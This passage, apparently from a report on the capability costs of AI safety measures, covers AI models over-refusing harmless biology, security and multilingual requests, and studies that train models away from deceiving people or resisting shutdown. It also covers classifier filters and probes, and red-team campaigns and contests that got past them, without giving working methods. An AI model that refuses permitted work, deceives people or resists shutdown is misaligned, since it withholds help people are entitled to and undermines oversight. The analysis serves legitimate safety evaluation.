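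Finally, the comparison has to account for chance. Training starts from random weights, and a number called a seed determines which ones. Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds produce slightly different scores, so a developer has to repeat the runs to tell whether the safety measure caused a 2-point loss. Few teams can afford to do this. Tice and colleagues trained each model once, and each run took about 20,000 hours of high-end chip time.

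### Leaving hazardous text out

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published ablation of a data filter. The team, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, focused on open models, whose weights anyone can download and whose refusals a user can undo with a little fine-tuning. They wanted to know whether a model that had never read about dangerous biology would be harder to make harmful.

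The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with the same architecture and settings, on 550 billion tokens each. The filter first flagged every document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms. Its strictest version dropped all flagged documents, which were 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. Less strict versions passed some or all of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored those it classified as harmless. The models trained on filtered data were given some of the remaining text twice to reach the same token total.

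The team measured hazardous knowledge with questions from WMDP-Bio, a public test of facts that are fairly harmless on their own but related to biological weapons. Random guessing scores 25%. In the table, MMLU is a broad exam, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The average also includes two common-sense tests.

| Filter | Hazard questions, options shown | Hazard questions, options hidden | MMLU | LAMBADA | Average of four general tests |
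|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 | 47.08 | 56.05 |
| Term list only | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 | 47.29 | 55.53 |
| Term list, with classifier in the final stage | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 | 54.05 | 57.88 |
| Term list and classifier throughout | 35.25 | 25.74 | 43.91 | 51.81 | 57.37 |

When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of hazard-related text, as an attacker might, did not bring them up to the unfiltered model's level. Safeguards added after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner.

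On the general tests, the filtered models scored between half a point lower and 1.8 points higher than the baseline. Most of the gain comes from LAMBADA, a test of finishing passages, where one filtered model improved by 7 points. Chance differences between runs, or the text that replaced the filtered documents, are more likely explanations for that improvement than the removal of virology text. If either can add 7 points to a score, it can also hide a loss of several points, so the averages are weaker evidence of "no loss" than they appear.

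The amount of compute attributed to the filtering itself depends on how it is measured. O'Brien and colleagues count arithmetic operations, and by that measure the most compute-intensive version of the filter added 0.83% to the compute needed to train one model. They also report that the filtering run occupied 80 chips for about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 chip-hours, while training a model took about 15,600. Measured in chip-hours, filtering therefore took about 18% as much compute as a training run. A developer arguing that filtering is expensive would prefer the 18% figure, and a claimant would prefer the 0.83% figure. Both figures overstate the compute per model if the developer trains several models on the same filtered text.

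### Whether the tests would notice a loss in the neighbouring field

A biosecurity filter is most likely to damage a model's knowledge of ordinary biology and medicine, so a fair test has to cover those subjects. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much data rather than too little. On a test set of scientific papers and web pages, their term list flagged 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The list included "inactivated vaccine", "bioinformatics" and "immunosuppressive therapies".

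The team tested high-school and college biology separately, but its report of no net degradation covers only abilities outside biology. It also left virology and medical genetics out of both its biology and non-biology tests, because those subjects overlap with the hazard questions. That is a sensible way to keep the hazard score separate, but the team could miss a decline in the model's usefulness to a vaccine researcher or a genetic counsellor.

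A more precise filter should do less damage to the neighbouring field. A document filter discards a whole news report because of one paragraph, while a token filter hides only the relevant words. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* compares the two on models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. These models are too weak to test for dangerous skills, so the experiment removes medical knowledge instead and uses biology as the neighbouring field to protect.

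At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed about one seven-thousandth of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model did, and about one thirtieth to match the document-filtered model. These fractions measure how much medical knowledge the filters removed, so a smaller fraction means the filter worked better. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, slightly below the baseline in biology, and about the same as the baseline in other subjects.

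The experiment also varied the strictness of the filter, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens from the training text of a 521-million-parameter model. For the same loss of medical knowledge, the model always lost less biology knowledge with the token filter than with the document filter. Both filters require the developer to choose a threshold, and stricter thresholds reduce performance on everything. Each threshold therefore produces a variant with a different loss of performance, and a developer who says that filtering reduced performance too much should be able to say which thresholds it tried.

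Some side effects appear only after fine-tuning. When the models were trained to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones, the version with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the baseline, but did not refuse ordinary questions notably more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones, which a biology exam would not have revealed.

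Shilov and colleagues tried to avoid discarding any text. Their method reserves a small set of weights in every layer of the model for the unwanted subject, in this case biology. Text labelled as biology can change only those weights. The method switches off the reserved weights for some of the other text, so that the model learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which removes most of the model's knowledge of biology. The method tolerates labelling mistakes, because biology text that nobody labelled still mostly changes the weights that already handle biology.

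The team trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia and compared this method with two document filters. It averaged the results over three runs, which makes this the best-replicated of these comparisons. The table gives the compute-equivalent cost in each subject. In the biology column, a high figure means the method worked.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
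|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filter out biology and the neighbouring fields | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Reserve weights for biology, then delete them | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models did better than the baseline on history and geography because of how the experiment was designed. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered ones trained on more history and geography text in place of the missing science. If an evaluator had tested only general knowledge, the filter that lowered performance in medicine and chemistry the most would have looked like the best of the three.

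The best method depends on how much biology knowledge must be removed. The baseline would have needed only 5% of its training to match the biology knowledge of the first filtered model, and 1% to match that of the model with deleted weights. Getting from 5% to 1% increased the knowledge lost in neighbouring fields from 7% to 38%. A hospital would probably prefer the simple filter. A developer worried about the last traces of dangerous knowledge might find the extra loss worthwhile. Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, so their results cannot show whether the biology knowledge left in either model would be enough to help someone do harm.

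Their method also lets a developer get two products from one training run, a full version for vetted biologists and a reduced one for the public. That would reduce the benefits lost, because the people who most need the knowledge could keep it. With the team's main settings, however, the full version learned biology poorly, with a compute-equivalent cost of 85% in that subject. Looser settings cut that to 30%, but the public version then kept more biology knowledge, and its cost fell from 99% to 88%.

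### Adding text instead of removing it

Tice and colleagues suspected that models pick up bad behaviour partly from stories and articles about AI that deceives people or resists being shut down. So they generated millions of documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and behaves well, often after considering the alternative, and added them to the ordinary training text without changing the rest. These documents made up about 1% of the training text of a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

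Each of the test's 4,174 questions described a situation and offered one acceptable and one harmful action. Harmful choices fell from 45% to 9% on the questions that the documents had been written around, and from 40% to 6% on the questions that the team had held back, so the model had not simply memorised answers. After both models had been fine-tuned and told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline still chose the harmful action 34% of the time and the variant 9%.

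The team describes the effect on capability as minimal. These are some of the scores after fine-tuning, in per cent. ARC Easy tests school science, PIQA physical common sense, and GSM8K simple mathematical word problems.

| Model | MMLU | ARC Easy | PIQA | GSM8K | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 53 | 85 | 66 | 35 | 49 |
| Examples throughout training | 51 | 74 | 55 | 30 | 45 |
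| Examples in the last tenth of training | 47 | 83 | 58 | 37 | 47 |
| Examples in a short extra stage at the end | 47 | 83 | 63 | 36 | 47 |

The average loss of 4 points obscures losses of 11 points on each of two tests, which are not minimal. But the examples may not have caused all of the loss. The model trained with them throughout also got its ordinary text in a different order from the baseline, and about 1% more text in total. The developers of the ordinary dataset had also tuned it to produce high scores on several of these tests, so almost any addition might have lowered the scores. The losses also varied with when the examples were added. Including them throughout training lowered the score by 11 points on ARC Easy and 2 on MMLU, while adding them late lowered it by 2 on ARC Easy and 6 on MMLU. Some of that variation is probably chance, but one run of each model isn't enough to tell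 how much.

The two late versions are the better comparison because they share the baseline's main pretraining run. Their average loss is about 2 points. These versions also make it easier to show that the alternative was available, because a developer could have added the short extra stage to a model it had already pretrained.

None of the seven tests measures how well the model does legitimate work on AI that behaves badly, such as helping a novelist write a convincing rogue computer or helping a security team list the ways an AI agent could evade its monitors. A model trained on millions of documents about virtuous AI might be worse at both. The capability tests did not measure over-refusal either.

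### When the baseline is a finished model with its safety training removed

Most researchers cannot train a large model twice, so some remove the safety training from a finished open model and use the stripped version as the baseline. *Who Pays More for Safety?* does this with four widely used models of 27 to 72 billion parameters. Both versions of each model answered harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. Another model judged which answer was more helpful. The safety cost is the stripped version's score in these comparisons, where 50% means neither version was better.

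In three of the four models, safety training reduced the usefulness of answers more in most of the other languages than in English. In many of those languages, it also reduced harmful answers by less than it had in English. Refusals explained only part of the lost usefulness. On two of the three sets of questions, the versions with and without safety training refused almost equally often in most cases, but the safety-trained version gave answers with fewer practical steps and narrower coverage.

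The size of the cost is less certain than the difference between languages. In a check on three of the models, the cost was 31.6% in English, 35.8% in Chinese, 41.2% in Thai and 44.3% in Korean. All of these are below 50%, so on balance the judge preferred the versions with safety training, even on questions chosen to provoke needless refusals. Either safety training improved the answers overall, or removing it damaged the models.

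To test the method, the study also trained a matched pair of models. Both started from the same pretrained 8-billion-parameter model and were trained on the same 60,000 multilingual examples. The study then trained one on 20,000 ordinary examples in the same languages and the other on 20,000 safety examples in English. The table compares that pair with a larger model from the same family (Qwen3) and that larger model's stripped version. The table omits Korean because the 8-billion-parameter models could not write it properly.

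| Language | Safety cost, matched pair (8 billion) | Safety cost, stripped baseline (32 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57.9% | 57.4% |
| Chinese | 41.5% | 55.6% |
| Vietnamese | 43.8% | 47.0% |
| Arabic | 41.4% | 44.1% |
| Thai | 39.5% | 45.0% |
| Simple average | 44.8% | 49.8% |

Safety training made the larger model's answers less helpful for English and Chinese speakers and more helpful for speakers of the other languages. These changes offset each other, so the average is almost exactly 50% and shows no overall loss of helpfulness. The safety training was also less effective in most of the languages where answers became more helpful. Qwen3's pattern is nearly the reverse of the other three models', so a developer cannot know which users will get less helpful answers without measuring each group.

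The agreement between the two columns, which the study treats as support for using stripped models, is only limited evidence for doing so. All the safety examples in the matched pair were in English, so English was always likely to show the highest cost. The pair also differs in more than safety, because one model got 20,000 multilingual examples where the other got English ones. In Chinese, the two methods' results differ by 14 points. The study attributes this to Qwen3's developer having done a lot of safety training in Chinese, which is plausible, but the models also differ in size and in the rest of their training.

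A model whose safety training has been removed may differ from one that never had it. Removal may harm other abilities. The study checked for this with ordinary tasks and found that the gap between the two versions was about the same in every language, to within 2 points on average. Damage to particular languages is therefore unlikely, but this check would not reveal damage that affected all languages equally. Removal can also be incomplete. A method aimed at refusals may not undo a tendency to give vague answers, and the comparison would then understate how much safety training reduces the model's usefulness. Finally, a developer that had skipped safety training would probably have spent the time and computing power on something else, and removing the training cannot reproduce the effects of that other work.

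A stripped baseline, like a helpful-only one, shows the total cost of safety training rather than the cost of the extra measure a claimant asks for.

### From small models to a frontier product

The largest models in the from-scratch experiments have 6.9 billion parameters. The unfiltered one in *Deep Ignorance* scored 45% on an exam where random guessing would score 25%, and its developers did not train it as a chatbot. The most capable commercial models are far larger and go through much more fine-tuning, so these results do not carry over to them unchanged.

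Filtering is the easiest part to scale up, because the compute it needs depends mainly on the amount of text, while training compute depends on the amount of text multiplied by the size of the model. If O'Brien and colleagues had trained a model ten times as large on the same text, their filter would have added about 0.08% to the training compute instead of 0.83%. A frontier developer would therefore struggle to argue that running such a filter was too expensive, although it might need a better and slower classifier.

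The safety benefit is harder to predict. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that filters removed more knowledge, relative to the baseline, as models grew. But it warns that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that slip through. A product that can search the web may also find information that the filter kept out of its training. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. So a claimant whose injury involved a chatbot with a search tool could not rely on the filter alone to show that the injury would have been prevented.

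Small models are also poor tests of whether filtering removes advanced skills, because they lack those skills to begin with. If a model cannot help design a vaccine trial, removing virology from its training data will not lower its score on that task. A frontier model that can help might lose a valuable skill. Filtering could also harm larger models less than small ones, since larger models learn more from each example and might reconstruct ordinary biology from the remaining text. The published experiments are therefore better evidence that general skills survive filtering than that specialist skills do.

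The kind of harm matters as much as the size of the model. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get from only a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or complying with harmful requests. They point to earlier experiments in which models trained on text from which toxic or otherwise harmful content had been removed were sometimes easier to manipulate. *Deep Ignorance* is therefore weak support for a claim that a chatbot would have treated a suicidal user better if its developer had left text about suicide out of the training data. *Alignment Pretraining* added examples that address tendencies, but its test questions covered risks such as deception and seeking power, not people in distress.

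Several frontier developers have said that they filter their pretraining data for harmful content, which helps a claimant show that filtering was feasible at that scale. But according to O'Brien and colleagues, none of them had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. A developer could supply better evidence without training a second frontier model. It could train pairs of smaller models at several sizes on its own data, one model in each pair with filtering and one without, and extrapolate the trend to the larger model.

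## The cost of filters added to a finished model

A developer can measure a filter's cost by running the same model with the filter on and off, without training the model twice. The best-documented filters are the Constitutional Classifiers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic has published figures for several versions since early 2025.

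### How a classifier screens a conversation

The classifier in such a filter is a language model fine-tuned to score how likely a text is to be harmful, instead of writing a reply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two of them. One reads the user's message. The other reads the answer as the model writes it and updates its score after every token, so the system can stop the answer partway.

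The team trained both classifiers using a "constitution", a written list of subjects to block and subjects to allow. Another model wrote sample requests and answers for each subject, and the team translated, rephrased and disguised these samples so that the classifiers would learn to recognise unusual versions. A developer can cover a new danger by rewriting the list and retraining the classifiers.

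An evaluator can record the model's answers once and run the classifiers over the recording. Comparing results with and without the classifiers on the same requests removes the chance differences between training runs that complicated the experiments on pretraining data. Trying another threshold takes almost no extra work, so a developer can compare many stricter and looser variants. Measuring what people do after a block, such as rephrasing the question or leaving for another product, requires a live trial.

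Sharma and colleagues also added the filters one at a time, testing the model on a sample of prompts that outside testers had written to defeat the safeguards. With ordinary safety training alone, the model gave a harmful answer to about 14% of them. The input classifier reduced this to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%.

### The first two versions

Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype, and 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it by the team's estimate. Nobody found a single method that made the model answer all ten forbidden questions in detail. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, so it could not have replaced the ordinary product.

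The team then greatly expanded the list of allowed subjects, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. The table shows the published figures for each version, including the 2026 system.

| Version | Weapons covered | Extra compute | Refusal figure | What the refusal figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | All four kinds | High | About 44% | Share of Claude.ai traffic refused |
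| Improved, broad | All four kinds | Not given | About 1.74% | False alarms on Claude.ai traffic |
| Improved, narrow (2025) | Chemical only | 23.7% | 0.38 points | Rise over the unguarded model, in 5,000 conversations |
| Two-stage with probe (2026) | All four kinds | About 1% | 0.05% | Share of live queries flagged |

The narrow 2025 version let through 4.4% of a set of machine-generated attacks, compared with 86% for the model alone. Unlike the prototype, it had not been tested against 3,000 hours of human attacks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a later public demonstration of a filter against chemical weapons, in which 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and one team found a method that worked on all eight questions. A claimant who cites the prototype's safety record together with the 0.38-point cost is therefore combining results from two different systems.

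The 23.7% figure is an estimate based on prices. Sharma and colleagues multiplied the average length of 1,000 requests and replies by the price per token that Anthropic charges customers for each model. The average request was about 19,300 tokens and the average reply about 600, so the input classifier processed 97% of the tokens. A product with short requests and long replies would have a different overhead.

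### Why the newer filter costs less

Much of the later saving in computation came from reusing work the main model already does. A model produces long lists of internal numbers at every layer as it processes text. A *linear probe* multiplies each of those numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that probes detected requests about biological weapons roughly as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size, with almost no extra computation. Retraining a copy of the main model's last layer worked slightly better than a separate classifier a quarter of the main model's size. Their computation figures for these two methods are only illustrative, because the real ones depend on confidential details of the model. They had also not tested the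 probes against people trying to defeat them.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, put a probe into a two-stage system. A cheap first check reads everything and passes anything suspicious to a more expensive classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. A false alarm at the first stage costs the user nothing, because it only triggers the second check. The cost per request is

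cost = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

where *c*₁ is the cost of the first check, *c*₂ the cost of the second, and *f* the share of traffic that reaches the second.

In an intermediate version, the first check was a small classifier that used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of *c*₂. In the final version, the first check is a probe that uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5%, so the total is about 0.055 of *c*₂. This eightfold reduction matches what the team reports. Newer models and better engineering also helped. An updated second classifier had already cut compute threefold by itself.

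One drawback of the design is that anything the first check misses never reaches the second classifier. The team therefore paid outsiders to attack each system. They found one serious weakness in the final version in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. This is encouraging, but a rate based on one discovery is very uncertain, and the team changed the rewards and half the target questions between campaigns.

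The two headline figures come from different deployments. The figure of about 1%, from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, is for the traffic of Claude Opus 4, a large and expensive model. The 0.05% refusal rate is for the traffic of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is cheaper to run, so the same filter would make up a larger share of its running cost.

### Refusal rates that cannot be subtracted

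Anthropic calls the 0.05% refusal rate an 87% drop from the original system's earlier figure of 0.38%. But in the 2026 paper's own comparison, the older design has a rate of only 0.073%, which would make the drop 32%.

| System | Compute, relative to the older design | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
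| Two stages, small classifier first | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, probe first | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The older design in this table is a rebuilt version of the 2025 system with different settings. It covers all four kinds of weapon, which should have increased refusals. But the team set its thresholds so that it refused only 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The 2025 thresholds had allowed up to 5% false alarms on single questions from WildChat and a rise of up to half a percentage point on longer conversations. The tighter limit is probably the main reason for the lower refusal rate.

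The two figures also use different units. The 2025 figure is a rise in the share of conversations with a refusal, while the 2026 figure is a share of queries. If a filter blocks one query in a conversation of 20, the refusal rate is 100% by conversation but 5% by query. The 2025 rise amounts to 19 conversations out of 5,000. Anthropic notes that it was not statistically significant, but that does not rule out a real increase.

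Even the rates within the table come from different weeks and from filters guarding different models. The final system refused more queries than the version before it, but that may be because users asked about different things. To compare two filters fairly, a developer would run both on the same traffic and count refusals the same way. Anthropic could have done this, because it measured the final system in a *shadow deployment*, in which a filter scores live traffic without blocking anything.

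A refusal rate also differs from the loss that a filter causes. Suppose users send 10,000 requests, and the model alone refuses 200 of them. A filter flags 50, but the model would have refused 30 of those anyway. If 5 of the other 20 are dangerous, the filter has wrongly taken away 15 answers:

- The filter's flag rate is 0.50%.
- The product's total refusal rate is 2.20%.
- The rise in refusals is 0.20 points.
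- The rise in wrong refusals is 0.15 points.

Each of these could appear in a report as "the refusal rate", but only the last measures lost benefits. Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that were refused. Some of those were presumably real attempts to get dangerous help, so the filter wrongly refused at most 0.05% of queries in that traffic.

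The average also includes many people who never ask about chemistry or biology. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably on harmless chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. The 2026 team found that its probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, even though the team had set all of them to the same overall refusal rate.

An evaluator can tell correct refusals from mistaken ones by labelling the requests beforehand. *BioFirewall* (2026), an outside study of safety screening in biology, gave Claude models biological sequences, some for toxins and some harmless. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 76% of the toxins and 7% of the harmless sequences, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences. These rates describe the whole product, including the model's own training, so they do not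 isolate the filter's effect. But they show that a specialist's experience can be far from the average over all users. The share of toxins counted as caught also changed about tenfold depending on whether the study treated refusals as detections or left them out.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have identical weights according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5 is for the general public and has extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and the development of frontier AI. Mythos 5 is for vetted organisations and lacks some of these. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead and the app displays a notice. Software that connects to Fable 5 directly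 gets a refusal unless its developer has set up this *fallback*.

When a fallback model answers a filtered request, the user loses only the difference between the two models' answers. That difference may be small for an everyday health question, but it can be large for security work. In a test of turning known Firefox crashes into working attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. The filter is meant to withhold that skill from attackers, but it also withholds it from people who test their own company's defences.

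At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that Fable 5 performed as well as Mythos 5 in the other sessions. Anthropic charges the same price per token for both models. The announcement does not include how much compute the new classifiers use or what share of fallbacks were mistakes.

Some readers took the 5% for an error rate. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief called it a "false-positive rate" and reported many more wrongly flagged security prompts in their own tests. The overall fallback rate can be low even when the rate in one field is high. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 sessions concern biology and all of them fall back, along with 15 others. The overall rate is 4.5%, but nobody can use the model for biology. On its help page, Anthropic tells people who work in cybersecurity to expect high fallback rates.

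Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In Leike's terms, it accepted a performance tax to reduce a time-to-deployment tax. By August it had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its own tests. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks, so professional researchers gained much less than people asking about their lab results. These results leave open whether the August filter shows that a narrower one was feasible in June.

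A filter's cost can also rise. After Amazon researchers found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their method in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says this classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding, but not how many more. It also says the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch. The compute figures don't include this development cost.

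These filters look for dangerous technical knowledge, so their costs do not apply to a filter for conversations with people in distress. According to the system card, the new model handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did, and Anthropic largely dealt with this through an easy change to the system prompt on Claude.ai. That change does not reach products that other companies build on the model.

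### What outsiders have tested

Anthropic built these filters and produced the published figures for their compute use and effect on live traffic. Outside testers have mostly studied how hard the filters are to defeat. The UK AI Security Institute got past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards on single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get through several steps of a longer task, but not reliably through a whole one. A public contest run with the security company Gray Swan tested Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5. It drew about 100,000 attempts and produced two methods that each worked on one task, but none that worked generally. Anthropic also reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the June change and found them extremely strong.

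These tests address risk reduction but do not show how much useful help the filters take away. The filters also make that harder for outsiders to study. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some organisations also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic now keeps all prompts for 30 days.

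Outsiders can at least count fallbacks to a weaker model when the product discloses them. At first, Fable 5's safeguards on AI development worked invisibly. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make those fallbacks visible too, in a statement that Willison, a software developer, reproduces on his blog. An independent group could then write harmless professional requests, have experts confirm that they are harmless, and measure how often each profession gets the weaker model.

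## Comparing models of equal capability

Outsiders who cannot retrain a defendant's model or switch off its filters can still compare it with a competitor's. If the competitor's chatbot gives half as many dangerous answers, its developer may have taken a precaution that the defendant skipped, but the difference could also arise because the chatbot is a year newer, had ten times as much training compute, or costs three times as much to run. A *capability-matched comparison* addresses one of these explanations by comparing the safety of models that perform equally well on a chosen set of useful tasks.

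### Safety scores that mostly track capability

Matching matters most when the safety test itself rewards capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how common this is. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense, and combined them into one number per model:

capability = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

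Here *z* is the model's result on a test, rescaled so that all tests have the same average and spread, and *w* is that test's weight. The weights make the total capture as much of the variation between models as possible. This single number captured about 71%, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others.

The team then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is the same, and −100% means it is reversed. Pairs of capability tests correlated at 67.5% on average, so a safety test that correlates that highly with capability is hard to tell apart from another capability test.

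| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgements | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting disguised harmful requests | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
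| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing" found that around half of the safety tests it examined tracked capability closely. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. On a test like TruthfulQA, a rival model can score better just because its developer paid for a larger training run. Its users do hear fewer falsehoods, but the score is not evidence that the defendant left out a precaution. On the sycophancy test, more capable models tended to score worse, so an old, weak model can look like the safer design.

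Ren and colleagues considered holding the model constant when comparing safety methods, but doubted that researchers would keep doing so because similar earlier norms had eroded. They preferred tests that do not reward capability. One of their examples is the Brier score, which measures both a model's accuracy and how well its confidence matches that accuracy. It can show which of two methods better calibrates a single model's confidence, but across different models it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy.

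Later studies confirm the problem on newer models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests. Tests meant to measure the same aspect of safety often ranked the models differently. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias test that developers report for a new commercial model, agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. A typical BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage does not say. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

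A safety test can also score a model as safer because it is less capable. AgentHarm gives models harmful tasks with several steps and counts a failed attempt as safe. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models that had completed AgentHarm and two other safety tests. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least capable models in the group, got the best AgentHarm score, which may partly reflect its inability to do the tasks. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, leaves failed runs out of its main safety score, and the more capable models generally scored as safer on it.

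### Four things to hold equal

Two models can be equal in several ways, and each kind of match answers a different question about feasibility.

| Held equal | Question it answers | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | Could the developer have finished the same model more safely? | Fine-tuning effort, capability, running cost |
| Training compute | Could the same training budget have produced a safer model? | Data, model size, capability, running cost |
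| Score on useful tasks | Could users have had the same help with less risk? | Training cost, running cost, release date, untested abilities |
| Running cost | Could the developer have served a safer model for the same money? | Capability, training cost, release date |

The experiments that filtered pretraining data compared models trained with roughly equal compute, and the comparisons with a filter on and off used the same model. Claimants usually can't do either with a competitor's product, so they will mostly rely on the last two approaches.

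Two models with the same training compute or the same score can differ widely in how much they cost to run. Training compute is roughly 6 × the number of weights × the number of training tokens, so a model with 10 billion weights trained on 1 trillion tokens uses the same training compute as one with 100 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. The larger model costs about ten times as much to run per token, because the compute needed for each token grows with the model's size. The cost of an answer also depends on its length. If a model one-tenth the size writes 30 times as many tokens to reach the same answer, that answer costs about three times as much.

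Two models can score equally on one set of tasks but differently on another. For example, two chatbots may tie on mathematics while only one writes good Korean. Anyone who matches models by capability therefore has to justify the choice of tasks as well as the result.

### Drawing a frontier

A single score for each product hides the fact that most models can run in several ways. Many reasoning models have an effort setting that controls how long they reason before answering, and a developer can make a filter stricter or looser. A fair comparison covers these settings:

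1. Choose tasks that represent what people use the product for, before seeing any results. Leave out tests of the dangerous skill itself, since a variant that lacks the skill is supposed to fail them.
2. Run each model at several settings, and record its success on the tasks, its rate of harmful answers and its cost.
3. Plot usefulness against harm. Keep only the points on the Pareto frontier, those that no other point beats on one measure without being worse on the other.
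4. Pick a level of usefulness that both models can reach, and compare their harmful answers there.

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has released one model, and a claimant proposes a rival's model as the safer alternative. Each company sells its model at a setting marked "standard".

| Model and setting | Tasks solved | Harmful answers | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, low effort | 58% | 3% | 0.5 cents |
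| Released, medium (standard) | 65% | 4% | 1.0 cents |
| Released, high | 72% | 7% | 2.0 cents |
| Rival, low effort | 60% | 2% | 0.8 cents |
| Rival, medium | 70% | 3% | 1.5 cents |
| Rival, high (standard) | 80% | 6% | 3.0 cents |

As sold, the released model gives harmful answers to 4% of the test prompts and the rival to 6%, so the developer can say that its product was safer. At equal usefulness, however, the rival is safer. If the rival's company sent half of all requests to its low setting and half to its medium setting, it would solve 65% of tasks, the same as the released model, with 2.5% harmful answers. The medium setting alone solves more tasks than the released model and gives fewer harmful answers. For each of the released model's settings, some rival setting is better on both measures, so only the rival's three settings are on the frontier.

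The half-and-half mixture, however, costs 1.15 cents per request, 15% more than the released model. Limited to 1 cent per request, the rival would solve about 63% of tasks, and 2.3% of its answers would be harmful. When cost is included as a third measure, no rival setting beats the released model on all three, so the released model returns to the frontier. The developer can then argue that it chose a cheaper product rather than a worse one, and the dispute becomes whether the mixture was worth an extra 0.15 cents per request.

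The matched comparison also does not establish causation. A fall in the failure rate from 4% to 2.5% means that the rival's design avoids at least 37.5% of the failures. Because that minimum is less than half, it does not show that the design would probably have prevented a particular injury.

The comparison works only where the two capability ranges overlap. The released model never solves more than 72% of the tasks, so the table does not show how safe it would be at 80%.

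### What real models look like at equal capability

Wang and colleagues found that models with similar scores on general knowledge and science often differ in safety, and that much of the difference is between companies. Three of the models in their study score within about a point of each other on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. In the safety columns, 1 is the best possible score.

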